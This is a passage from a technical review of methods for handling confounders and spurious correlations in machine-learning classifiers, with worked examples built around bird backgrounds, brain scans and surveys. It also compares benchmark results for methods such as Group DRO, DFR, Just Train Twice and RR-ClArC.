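The method converged more slowly when there were many confounders or when the image revealed more about the confounder. If the image revealed the confounder perfectly, the estimate didn't converge at all. That could matter in practice, since in the study by Weber and colleagues, a simple classifier could predict sex almost perfectly from one set of chest X-ray representations.

In the test on real images, the researchers trained networks to predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the data to create strong links between drinking and both sex and age, treating sex as the signal the network should find and age as the confounder. On test data without the link to age, an ordinary network had an AUC of about 0.70 when trained on age-balanced data and 0.62 when trained on confounded data. Controlling for age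 recovered most of the difference, but only when the network and the last layer were fitted to separate data. Splitting the data into three parts instead of two made the results more consistent.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. All the corrected models were versions of the same method, so the experiment doesn't show whether that method beats weights or penalties on real scans. Sex was also a strange choice of signal, because a network could do well by recognising male brains, which is the paper's own example of a shortcut. The experiment therefore tests whether controlling for age preserves another known signal, not whether the network can find brain changes related to drinking. When the researchers also controlled for sex, most of the predictive power disappeared, as they expected.

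### When to use a penalty and when to use a control variable

Makar and colleagues obtained good results by penalising dependence on the confounder, while Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that such penalties fail. The two appear to conflict because they make different assumptions about the confounder. Makar and colleagues study a purely spurious link between bird and background, so there is no real effect to estimate. Pfeuffer and colleagues consider age, which would affect disease whatever the population's mix of ages.

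For a purely spurious confounder, a penalty and a control variable have the same target. Each background shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount, which Matton and colleagues give as

$$\lambda(v) = \log\frac{P(V=v \mid Y=1)}{P(V=v \mid Y=0)}.$$

If 90% of birds appear on their matching background and both kinds are equally common, a water background adds about 2.2 to the log-odds of a waterbird, and a land background subtracts about 2.2. When the bird's pixels alone imply a 70% chance of a waterbird, the model therefore predicts 95% on water and 21% on land. A separate term for the background could account for this shift and leave the correct 70%.

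A photograph shows its background completely, so the network can learn the shift itself, and the data don't determine how to divide the shift between the two terms. The simulated estimates failed to converge in this situation. Weights and penalties don't require that division, so they are better suited to the bird photographs.

In the hospital example, a penalty fails even on data weighted as Makar and colleagues recommend. If Z, e and the noise all have variance 1, the best linear predictor on the weighted data is about 1.57X, not X. Weighting removes age's real effect on the disease, which distorts the relationship between disease and scan.

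A penalty can still work when the confounder has its own effect, provided the useful part of the input is unrelated to the confounder. Suppose a scan showed both a lesion that caused disease at any age and a harmless feature that revealed age. Making the predictions unrelated to age would leave them depending only on the lesion, as they should. The penalty fails in the hospital example because brain ageing both reveals age and contributes to disease.

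Control variables work only if the effects of the confounder and the input add together. If brain ageing did more harm to older patients, no single function of the scan could describe its effect. Veitch and colleagues also note that when an unobserved common cause changes how the input affects the outcome, that relationship can differ between populations, and no method can learn it from only one.

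### Should effects that pass through the brain be removed?

In the hospital example, each unit of age adds 3 to the disease score, 2 directly and 1 by ageing the brain. Including Z as a control variable attributes the 1 that comes through the brain to the scan. Regressing Z out of the scan's estimated effect removes that 1 and leaves e. The choice depends on whether the question is how much the state of the brain adds to a patient's disease score, which X measures, or how much worse the brain is than expected at that age, which e measures.

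A researcher who wants to know how the brain contributes to alcohol misuse should normally keep the pathway from age through the brain, because a change in the brain can matter whatever caused it. The argument for removing that pathway is stronger if the aim is to treat older and younger people alike. Pfeuffer and colleagues suggest that researchers could remove the effects that some confounders have through the brain and only control for other confounders.

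In the hospital example, removing this pathway discards half the variance of the scan's effect. It also requires knowing the patient's age when making the prediction, since e is X − Z, whereas the averaged prediction needs only the scan.

Heavy drinking can change the brain, which complicates the argument. To the extent that drinking explains what the scan shows, age's effect on drinking doesn't pass through the brain. The method would still split the prediction into a scan term and an age term, but the scan term would no longer measure what the brain contributes to misuse. The data would be closer to the bird example, where the label shapes the image.

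An unrecorded confounder can also distort the scan's term. *Artemis* (2026), which adjusts brain networks for age, sex and education, names socioeconomic status and medication as factors it doesn't consider. Even recorded confounders can be so numerous that it is hard to decide how to handle them. *Hierarchical modelling of functional brain networks in population and individuals* cites a list of 602 for UK Biobank brain imaging and reports no consensus on whether to remove them before making predictions. The researchers removed a reduced set to make their results easier to interpret, but they acknowledge that someone who only wants the highest accuracy might leave them in.

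## When the signal measures the confounder imperfectly

The corrections above mostly assume that the recorded confounder is accurate. Suppose instead that, for the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, where background and bird match 90% of the time, the team has only a confounder proxy: background labels from an automatic tagger. The tagger is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the bird or to anything else in the image.

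The recorded background matches the bird in 740 images. In 720 of them, the actual background matches the bird and the tagger is right, and in the other 20, it doesn't match and the tagger is wrong. The team balances the data on the recorded background by giving each of the 740 images a weight of 0.5/0.74 and each of the remaining 260 a weight of 0.5/0.26.

| True background | Recorded background | Images | Weight of each image | Total weight |
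|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | Matches | 720 | 0.676 | 486 |
| Matches the bird | Doesn't match | 180 | 1.923 | 346 |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 80 | 1.923 | 154 |
| Doesn't match | Matches | 20 | 0.676 | 14 |

The recorded background is now independent of the bird, but the true background still matches the bird in 83% of the weighted data (486 + 346 out of 1,000). This remaining association is called residual confounding. A classifier that uses only the background would score 83% on the weighted data, compared with 50% if the weights had balanced the true background.

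The weights fail because 180 of the 260 images the team weights up as exceptions are ordinary images that the tagger got wrong. A better tagger helps, but less than one might expect. After balancing, the true match rate is 66% with a tagger that is 95% accurate and 54% with one that is 99% accurate.

The team can't fix this by choosing more extreme weights either. If it drops the 740 apparent matches and trains only on the 260 apparent exceptions, the true background still matches the bird in 69% of them. Among weights that depend only on the bird and the recorded background, the only ones that balance the true background are about −0.93 for apparent matches and 6.48 for apparent exceptions. With negative weights, a flexible network can lower its training loss by getting the apparent matches badly wrong. These weights also reduce the effective sample size to about 87, and the team can calculate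 them only if it knows how often the tagger is right.

Imperfect labels can still be worth using. *SpurCon* (2026), which corrects medical-image classifiers using a few expert labels, reports that its method beat the baseline even when 20% of those labels were wrong.

### Attenuation and how to correct it

Errors in a measurement weaken its correlations with everything else, an effect called attenuation. In the example, bird has a correlation of 0.8 with true background but only 0.48 with recorded background. A team that looked only at the recorded values would underestimate how badly confounded its data were.

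Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, met this problem when predicting whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles from the words in their tweets, with gender as the confounder. As in the hospital example, their basic correction includes gender as a control variable and then averages the predictions over it. When the recorded gender is noisy, the model attributes some of gender's effect to words that reveal gender, and averaging doesn't remove that part.

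They measured performance with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On test data where the link between gender and city was weaker than in training, F1 was 0.79 without correction and 0.85 with correction using the true gender labels. As they corrupted up to 20% of those labels, the standard deviation of F1 across test sets where this link differed rose from 0.028 to 0.062, so performance again depended more on the confounder.

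Their remedy first estimates the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

$$r = r'\sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_z}}.$$

Here $V_e$ is the variance of the errors and $V_z$ is the variance of the true confounder, which they estimate by subtracting $V_e$ from the variance of the recorded values. For the birds, $V_e$ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the recorded variance is 0.25, so $V_z$ is 0.09. The formula turns the observed 0.48 back into 0.8. (It is exact here because the two backgrounds are equally common and the tagger is equally accurate on both.)

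The second step changes some of the predicted genders until their correlation with city is close to the estimate, while keeping the predictions as probable as possible according to the gender classifier. With the best gender classifier available (F1 of 0.784), this reduced the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021. In the most extreme tests, it raised F1 by 10 to 15 points and performed almost as well as using the true genders. Discarding users whose gender was uncertain hardly helped.

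The correction depends on the accuracy of the gender classifier. When the researchers degraded that classifier to an F1 of 0.557, the standard deviation was 0.124 with the correction and 0.072 without it. On a second task, identifying smokers, correcting for gender also lowered performance by about five points when the link between gender and smoking hadn't changed. The classifier's error rate is measured on a separate set of users, so the estimate of r will be wrong if its accuracy differs on the main dataset.

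### Anchor regression

Landeiro and Culotta tried to recover the correction that accurate labels would have given. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) asked how much protection an uncorrected noisy measurement provides, assuming that all relationships are linear.

Let U be an unobserved confounder with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

$$X = U + e, \qquad Y = U + \text{noise},$$

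where e also has variance 1. A predictor γX leaves the residual R = (1 − γ)U − γe + noise. If U's mean square changes from 1 to s in a new population, the mean squared error becomes $(1-\gamma)^2 s + \gamma^2$ plus the variance of the noise.

The best γ is s/(s + 1), so it depends on how large a shift we expect. It is 0.5 for the training population and 0.83 for s = 5. Setting γ to 1 makes the error the same in every population, but is a poor choice unless the shift is very large. Excluding the noise in Y, γ = 1 gives an error of 1 on the training population, compared with 0.5 for the best predictor.

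Anchor regression, an earlier method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a compromise between the two. It adds a penalty on the part of the residual that the confounder can predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[R \mid U])^2\big].$$

In the example, the penalty is λ(1 − γ)². The ordinary error plus this penalty equals the error in a population where s is 1 + λ. Minimising the sum therefore minimises the worst error over all shifts up to that size, which is s = 5 when λ = 4.

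Now replace U with a noisy measurement W. Its reliability ρ is the share of its variance that comes from U. If W is U plus independent noise of variance 1, then ρ = 0.5. W can predict only half as much of the residual's variance as U could, so the penalty shrinks to λρ(1 − γ)² and the protection to

$$s \le 1 + \lambda\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3.$$

The model's γ is now 0.75. In this example the mistake increases the error only slightly, from 0.833 to 0.875 at s = 5, again excluding the noise in Y.

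If the team knew the reliability, it could double λ to 8 and restore the original protection. But it can't determine the reliability from X, Y and a single W. A weak correlation between W and X could mean that W measures the confounder badly, or that the confounder has little effect on X. Oberst and colleagues give a set of variances and covariances that fits any reliability from 0.06 to 1. Suppose the team assumes 0.5 and sets λ to 8. If the true reliability is 0.25, it gets protection only up to 3. If the true reliability is 1, it gets protection up to 9 and loses accuracy by guarding against shifts nobody expected.

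A second measurement W′ solves the problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RW']}{\mathbb{E}[WW']}.$$

With one measurement, the denominator was E[W²] = 2, and half of that was noise. With two, the denominator is E[WW′], which is 1 because independent errors cancel. The penalty is again λ(1 − γ)², and the protection returns to 5. If the two measurements shared half of their error variance, the denominator would be 1.5 and the protection would reach only 3.7. Both measurements must also respond to every part of the confounder. If one tracks income and the other education, neither can be used to estimate the other's noise.

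In simulations, the version with two measurements performed like anchor regression with the true confounder, while the version with one became more like ordinary regression as the noise increased. The test on real data was less informative. Oberst and colleagues predicted air pollution in five Chinese cities, using temperature as the measurement and holding out one season at a time. In 11 of the 20 cases, cross-validation selected no penalty. In the other nine, the average error fell from 0.537 to 0.531, whether the method used temperature itself, one noisy copy of it or two. The copies had a reliability of 0.9, so there was little noise for the second copy to correct.

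### Negative controls and bridge functions

The second measurement can be a different variable from the first. In medicine, researchers use negative controls, variables that share the confounder but lack the causal link under study. *Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (Singh, 2020) describes a study of whether mammography screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Women who attend screening may look after their health in other ways too, and nobody had measured those habits.

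The study used two negative controls:

- Death from other causes is a negative control outcome, because a mammogram shouldn't affect it.
- Visiting the dentist is a negative control treatment, because it shouldn't affect breast cancer.

Yet screened women were less likely to die of other causes, and women who went to the dentist were less likely to die of breast cancer. The researchers concluded that adjusting for income, education and several other variables had not removed all the confounding from their estimates.

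Negative controls can also correct the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among women with the same screening history, those who visit the dentist have 2 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000 and 10 fewer deaths from other causes. Dental visits cause neither difference, so both come from the confounder. The confounder therefore affects breast cancer deaths one-fifth as much as other deaths. Now suppose that screened women have 3 fewer breast cancer deaths per 1,000 than unscreened women, and 5 fewer deaths from other causes. The confounder accounts for one-fifth of 5, or 1, of the 3 fewer breast cancer deaths, and screening prevents the other 2.

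This calculation assumes that the effects add together and are linear. The general version uses a bridge function h, which converts the negative control outcome W into a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Among people with the same value of the confounder U, the average of h must equal the average outcome they would have under treatment d:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(W,d) \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[Y(d) \mid U].$$

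*Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) explains that if this holds for every value of U, averaging h over the whole population gives the average outcome under d, and the calculation no longer involves U. In the screening example, h is the sum of one-fifth of W, the effect of screening, and a constant.

Since nobody observes U, the negative control treatment Z is needed to find h. Researchers look for a function that satisfies

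$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D, Z] = \mathbb{E}[h(W,D) \mid D, Z],$$

where D is the treatment each person actually received. Every term here involves only observed variables. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) points out that without knowing the bridge function, one generally can't identify the effect, even with full knowledge of how the confounder is distributed.

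The strange weights in the bird example work on the same principle, because they average to the correct weight within each true group. Among images whose true background matches the bird, the tagger is right 80% of the time, so the average weight is 0.8 × (−0.93) + 0.2 × 6.48 = 0.56, which is the weight accurate labels would have given. The average for true exceptions is 5, which is also correct.

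The method needs measurements that carry enough information about the confounder. The usual condition is completeness, which requires that no function of the confounder, other than zero, average to zero at every value of the measurement. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) states this condition for both negative controls. A yes-or-no measurement of a confounder with three levels fails it, because some differences between the levels don't show up in the measurement. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that even when the method succeeds, it identifies outcomes under treatment but not, in general, how common each value of the confounder U is or how the outcome depends on U.

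### Predicting in a new population

A related group of methods aims to predict well in a new population where the hidden confounder U has a different distribution. They assume latent shift, meaning that only the distribution of U changes, while inputs, outcomes and measurements depend on U as before. These methods do not try to ignore the confounder, because the best predictor uses whatever information the input contains about U, adjusted for how common each value of U is in the new population.

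Early solutions needed several extra variables. According to *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025), Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used both a noisy measurement of U and a concept variable through which the input affects the outcome. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, need only one confounder proxy with a limited number of values, and only in training. A family's socioeconomic status might be the hidden confounder, for example, with the father's occupation as its measurement. Their method has three steps:

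1. Train a network to predict the measurement from the input by way of a few hidden classes, which stand for the values of U.
2. Train a separate predictor for each class, and weight the predictors by how probable each class is for a given input.
3. In the new population, estimate how common each class has become and adjust the weights.

The measurement must have at least as many values as there are classes, and it must be unrelated to the input within each class. Each class must also be recognisable from some inputs. If every class reaches a probability of at least η for some input, the error in the estimated class probabilities is at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). That ratio is 0.125 when η is 0.9 and 2 when η is 0.6, where the bound is useless. Detailed inputs such as images therefore help. In the previous section, an image that fully revealed the confounder made it impossible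 to separate the two effects, but a predictor that is allowed to use the confounder doesn't have to separate them.

When the measurement can't distinguish some values of the confounder, data from several sufficiently different populations can make up for this, as Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) show in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. In their example, a company wants to predict how long a new manufacturer's drones will fly. Manufacturing quality is the hidden confounder, and an inspector's rating is the measurement.

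Suppose quality can be good, medium or poor, but the inspector can't tell good from medium, so the ratings distinguish only sound drones (good or medium) from poor ones. Manufacturer A's drones of one design fly for 20 minutes on average, and 80% of them are sound. Manufacturer B's drones of the same design fly for 15 minutes on average, and 30% are sound. If half of the new manufacturer's drones are sound, its mix equals 0.4 of A's plus 0.6 of B's, so the predicted flight time is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 17 minutes. This still works if the ratings are noisy, because the new manufacturer's ratings are the same blend of A's and B's ratings.

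Formally, the table of class shares, with one row per population and one column per class, must have rank equal to the number of classes. If 80% of the drones from both A and B were sound, the second manufacturer would add no information and the condition would fail.

The second condition is harder to verify. Good and medium drones must fly equally long, or occur in the same proportions at every manufacturer. If all of the new manufacturer's sound drones were medium and good drones flew longer, the prediction of 17 minutes would be too high, and the error would not show in the ratings. With two manufacturers and two classes, any pair of flight times fits the model. A third manufacturer would allow a partial check, since the first two should predict its average.

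Rahiminasab and colleagues tested a method that also chooses which examples to have measured. With the largest shift on one synthetic dataset, its mean squared error was 0.40, compared with 1.09 for the closest earlier method and 0.20 for a model with access to all the data from the new population. On data based on US census records, the figures were 0.132, 0.150 and 0.128. With the smallest shifts, simpler methods sometimes did slightly better. The researchers generated the confounder, the measurement and the outcome in every dataset. The competing methods received randomly chosen examples, so part of the advantage may come from the choice of examples.

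### Asking people what is missing

People can sometimes supply a measurement that no dataset contains. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) gave annotators training examples with their labels and asked for additional reasons why the input might lead to that label. An annotator told that a thin patient has heart disease might suggest that the patient smokes. The method then trains a model to do well even if the mix of inputs and suggested reasons changes. The annotators aren't needed once the model is in use.

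The suggestions can be wrong about individual patients, provided they occur about as often as the true causes do among patients with the same features and diagnosis. The researchers prove a bound on the extra loss. The bound grows as the gap between the distributions of suggested and true causes widens, and as the subpopulations the model must protect get smaller. They report improvements of 5–10% in recognising digits confounded by rotation and 1.5–5% in analysing New York police stops confounded by location.

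Since annotators see the label, their errors probably depend on it, so this kind of data doesn't suit methods that require independent errors. The data also reflects the annotators' beliefs. If they overestimate how many thin heart patients smoke, the model is trained for the wrong shift.

### An implausible effect that survives 20 controls

Researchers often hope that many imperfect controls will add up to a good one. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) tests this hope on a deliberately unlikely claim, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale substances such as glue, petrol or spray paint. The data come from 56,705 respondents to a US survey on drug use.

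After Press controlled for demographic, economic and health variables, one extra day of drinking per week was associated with a 9% to 23% higher rate of use for each of the 11 inhalants, all statistically significant. Controlling for marijuana use as well made four of the associations non-significant. Adding the use of seven hallucinogens did the same to three more, and adding cigarette use to one more. Three remained significant after more than 20 controls: spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide. A more likely explanation than drinking itself is a trait such as thrill-seeking, which each question about substance use measures badly.

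Press then simulated a survey in which one hidden trait influences every answer and no answer affects any other. Each yes-or-no answer agrees with the trait with probability p, so any two answers have a correlation of r = b², where b = 2p − 1. One answer plays the part of inhalant use, another plays alcohol, and k − 1 others are controls. By trial and error, Press found formulas for the average coefficient on alcohol in a logistic regression, which should be zero, and for its standard error with N respondents:

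$$\hat\beta \approx \frac{3b^2}{k}, \qquad \hat\sigma \approx \frac{4 + 12b^5}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{k - (1+b)/4}{k}.$$

With r = 0.15, eight controls and 50,000 respondents, the coefficient is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.018. For a rare outcome, that would look like a significant 5% increase in risk. A larger survey would make the false effect look even more significant, because it would shrink the standard error without shrinking the coefficient.

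These formulas probably understate the problem. The paper's equation includes an intercept, but its printed code fits the regression without one. With an intercept, the usual algebra for equally correlated variables gives a coefficient of roughly 4r/(1 + (k − 1)r) when the correlations are weak. In the same example, the coefficient is 0.27, down from 0.60 with no controls, so eight controls remove only a little over half of the false effect. Without an intercept, the same algebra gives 0.054, close to Press's 0.05. The survey analysis used the same code, but its columns for sex or race may have served as an intercept.

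In the simulated survey, the negative-control calculation would remove the false effect completely, with one control answer as the negative control outcome and another as the negative control treatment. The trait affects the negative control outcome exactly as much as it affects inhalant use, so subtracting leaves zero. The calculation would be much less reliable in a real survey, because answers about different drugs share errors, such as those caused by reluctance to admit to using any of them.

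### Which assumptions can be checked

| Assumption | Can data check it? |
|---|---|
| The error rate of a confounder proxy is known | Yes, with true values for a random sample |
| Two measurements have independent errors | Not from those two alone; further measurements allow a partial check |
| Negative controls lack the causal link under study | Usually not; this depends on knowledge of the subject |
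| Negative controls respond to the confounder | Partly, through associations that nothing else should produce |
| The available populations differ enough | Approximately, from how much the measurements vary between them |
| Confounder values that look alike lead to the same outcomes | Only indirectly |
| No important confounder is missing | No |

A common check on the last assumption is to add controls one at a time and see whether the estimate stops changing. Press argues that this proves little, because the estimate can also stop changing when the survey has no question about the confounder that matters. Singh advises against using negative controls when nobody knows the subject well enough to defend them. The bridge function shouldn't depend on the negative control treatment, but if it does, *Coupling Generative Modeling and an Autoencoder with the Causal Bridge* (2025) provides a bound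 on the average error.

The error rate is the easiest to check, but a small sample isn't enough. If the bird team labelled 100 backgrounds by hand and found the tagger right on 80, the 95% margin of error would be about eight points, and the true match rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. Labelling 1,000 images would narrow the range to between 87% and 94%. The team would then have about 100 real exceptions with accurate labels, and it might do better to balance those images and refit the last layer on them.

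## Inferring the confounder when nobody has labelled it

Most of the corrections described so far require someone to have suspected the confounder and recorded it, at least roughly. If nobody on the bird team has thought about backgrounds, the team has only its photographs, their labels and the network it trained on them. Several methods are meant to extract a substitute for the missing confounder labels from that network, using its mistakes, clusters in its representations or explanations, individual features inside it, or changes in its weights during fine-tuning.

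### What images and labels can't reveal

Each of these methods has to assume something about how shortcuts differ from other features. The case of the bird and habitat teams showed why an assumption is needed when background and bird match perfectly, and one is still needed when the match is imperfect.

Suppose each photograph is reduced to two yes-or-no cues. Cue A agrees with the label 90% of the time, cue B agrees 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Cue A could be the background and cue B a distant, blurry bird, or A could be the bird and B the background. The table of cues and labels is the same in both cases, so a procedure that uses only this table will remove the same cue in both, and in one case that cue is the bird.

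Real networks provide more evidence about the confounder, such as which cue they learn first. This evidence helps only if networks tend to learn shortcuts first, which the data can't confirm.

### The mistakes of a weak model

Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the training images it gets wrong, and gives those images several times the weight when training a second network. The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut first, so that most of the images it gets wrong are ones where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

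Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how well this should isolate the exceptions. Let ρ be the share of images whose background matches the bird, and let the first network's answer follow the background except in a small share ε of cases. Then

$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

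For the 1,000 photographs with a 90% match and an ε of 2%, the first network gets 98 of the 100 exceptions and 18 of the 900 ordinary images wrong. Exceptions make up 84% of the errors but 10% of the data. If each error counts 11 times when training the second network, ordinary images and exceptions have equal total weight, much as they would with true confounder labels.

But someone has to choose the factor of 11 and decide when to stop training the first network. If it trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to collect. The method also fails if the first network isn't using the shortcut. A network that ignores the background but recognises only 85% of birds makes 150 errors, of which 15 are exceptions. Exceptions are then 10% of the errors, the same share as in the data, so giving the errors more weight doesn't change the match rate. The errors also include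 mislabelled images.

Later methods use similar signals. XRM trains two networks, each on a separate half of the data, and looks for each network's confident mistakes on the other half, which that network can't have memorised. EIIL searches for the division of the data that most violates an invariance condition, then passes that division to another training method.

Garg and colleagues build the division into the final model, which they call a neural classification tree. After the first round of training, each class splits into an easy branch for the images the network got right and a hard branch for those it got wrong. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives both its class and its probable group.

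On Waterbirds, 82.2% of landbirds on water ended up in the hard landbird branch, while 92.3% of landbirds on land stayed in the easy one. Landbirds on land are so common that they could still outnumber those on water in the hard branch. Out of 1,000 landbirds, if 95% were on land, the hard branch would receive 41 of the 50 on water and as many as 73 of the 950 on land. On images of skin lesions, where coloured patches next to the lesion act as the shortcut, the hard branch received only 47.3% of the benign lesions without a patch.

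The paper also argues that separate branches can outperform any single classifier. In its Gaussian example, the best single classifier has a worst-group error of about 16%, while two specialised classifiers, one for ordinary images and one for exceptions, each have an error of about 1%. This comparison is too generous to the branches because it assumes that the images are already sorted, whereas the tree has to sort new images itself. If we already know that a bird is on the wrong background, we can work out which bird it is from the background.

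### Distance from the class centre

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simple features are not always spurious. If the task is to name a digit's colour, for example, the simple feature is the right one. They assume instead that a network becomes biased when the spurious feature is stronger than the intended one, and that this bias leaves a visible trace in the representation.

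In their model, a representation contains one number for the background, which is B or −B, one for the bird, which is 1 or −1, and some noise. With B = 2 and a 90% match, the average waterbird is at (1.6, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.6, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is about 13 from the waterbird centre but only 4.2 from the landbird centre, so it stands out as an image that is closer to the wrong class. In general, the exceptions stand out when

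$$(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1.$$

With B = 1, they stay closer to their own centre and the method finds nothing.

After splitting a class in two, the method averages the centres of the two parts with equal weight. For waterbirds, the centres (2, 1) and (−2, 1) average to (0, 1), which contains no information about the background. The method then learns to rescale each number in the representation so that images move towards these corrected centres, which shrinks the background number to zero. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the rescaled representations. The network doesn't change, so this takes only minutes. Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training.

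A waterbird could also be far from the centre of its class because it is a chick or half of it is out of the frame. The model includes no such birds, since only the background varies much within a class. In real data, the method would treat whatever makes an image resemble the wrong class as spurious.

### Clusters of explanations

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced earlier, groups images by why the network classified them as it did. It usually starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the network's output score and passes it backwards. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has a score and the scores add up to the output. SpRAy then measures the similarity of any two heatmaps,

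$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and uses the resulting graph to place similar heatmaps close together on a map. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones show a shortcut.

SpRAy relies on the assumption that images classified by the same cue have similar heatmaps, which differ from those of images classified by another cue. Delzer and Bender found that this often didn't hold. On tissue images from two hospitals, they wanted SpRAy to separate the hospitals' different colour casts, but it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. On celebrity photographs, they were looking for gender, but it often grouped people by background colour. The network may have been using these features as shortcuts, so SpRAy could have detected real shortcuts while missing the confounders the researchers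 were looking for.

The procedure also required a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They had to try different layers of the network, and good-looking heatmaps didn't reliably lead to good clusters. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the confounder could have got the same results.

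### Accuracy by amount of labelling

Garg and colleagues compare worst-group accuracies for methods that use different amounts of labelling. Correct-n-Contrast infers groups from a first network's errors and adds training on contrasts between them. GEORGE clusters representations, and ExMap clusters heatmaps. The digit task is to separate 0–4 from 5–9 when the training data contain very few 8s.

| Confounder labels used | Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour | Digits with few 8s |
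|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| Validation only | DFR | 92.1% | 86.9% | 97.1% |
| Validation only | Correct-n-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% | 92.8% |
| Validation only | EIIL | 87.3% | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| Validation only | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| None | ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% |
| None | Neural classification tree | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% |
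| None | GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% |
| None | Ordinary training | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% |

ExMap beats Group DRO on Waterbirds without confounder labels, but this is weak evidence that labels hardly matter. Many of these figures come from earlier papers with their own tuning, so small differences mean little. On the digits, the tree and Just Train Twice did slightly worse than ordinary training.

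Methods that use confounder labels only for validation are often misleadingly called label-free. Just Train Twice needs those labels to choose settings such as the weight on errors, and DFR uses them to fit its last layer. Even the methods in the "None" rows benefit indirectly on Waterbirds, because its validation set is balanced, so choosing the model with the best average accuracy favors models that rely less on the shortcut.

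### A test with scarce data and confounded validation sets

Delzer and Bender removed that advantage in their reproducibility study of April 2026. They used five image tasks:

- judging the brightness of a square, with the background's brightness as the confounder
- recognising a smile, with the opacity of a watermark
- recognising blond hair, with gender
- detecting breast cancer in tissue, with the colour cast of the hospital
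- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size

For each of the first four tasks, they made one version where the confounder matched the label in 98% of images and another where only one group was rare. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images with the same spurious correlation, so a rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset was too small to resample, so they kept its natural imbalance, which made nine datasets in all.

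One study applied five corrections separately to the same ordinary network. Three were Group DRO, DFR and counterfactual knowledge distillation. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in which the representation changes with the confounder among images of one class. P-ClArC gives every image the same value along this direction, while RR-ClArC keeps the direction but penalises the network if its output changes when the representation moves along it.

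The table averages their results. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, so the last two columns compare true and inferred labels on those five.

| Method | Average group accuracy, nine datasets | Worst-group accuracy, nine datasets | Average group accuracy, five datasets, true labels | Same five, inferred labels |
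|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 63.7% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% | 85.0% | – |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage no other method had. On one version of the tissue images, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

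The setting put DFR and Group DRO at a disadvantage. DFR usually had only 32 images for refitting the last layer, all taken from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still made mistakes, it had the best worst-group accuracy, 70.8%. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it was used to correct one that had already fitted the data.

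The quality of the inferred labels varied widely. They were almost perfect for the squares. For one version of the smile dataset, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that really had 10, and only six of the 30 (20%) belonged there. It produced nothing usable for blond hair, and the table leaves out cases like this, where inference failed completely.

Average group accuracy fell by one to four points with inferred labels, but much of this drop could be luck, because model selection was unreliable. When a group has only two validation images, misclassifying one of them lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points. If a researcher tries hundreds of settings, some of the resulting models will classify both images correctly by chance.

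On one version of the squares, where inferred and true labels were nearly identical, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 53.6% with the true labels and 75.2% with the inferred ones. On the follicles with inferred labels, its validation scores barely predicted its test scores. Group DRO was more consistent, probably because it has fewer settings to choose from.

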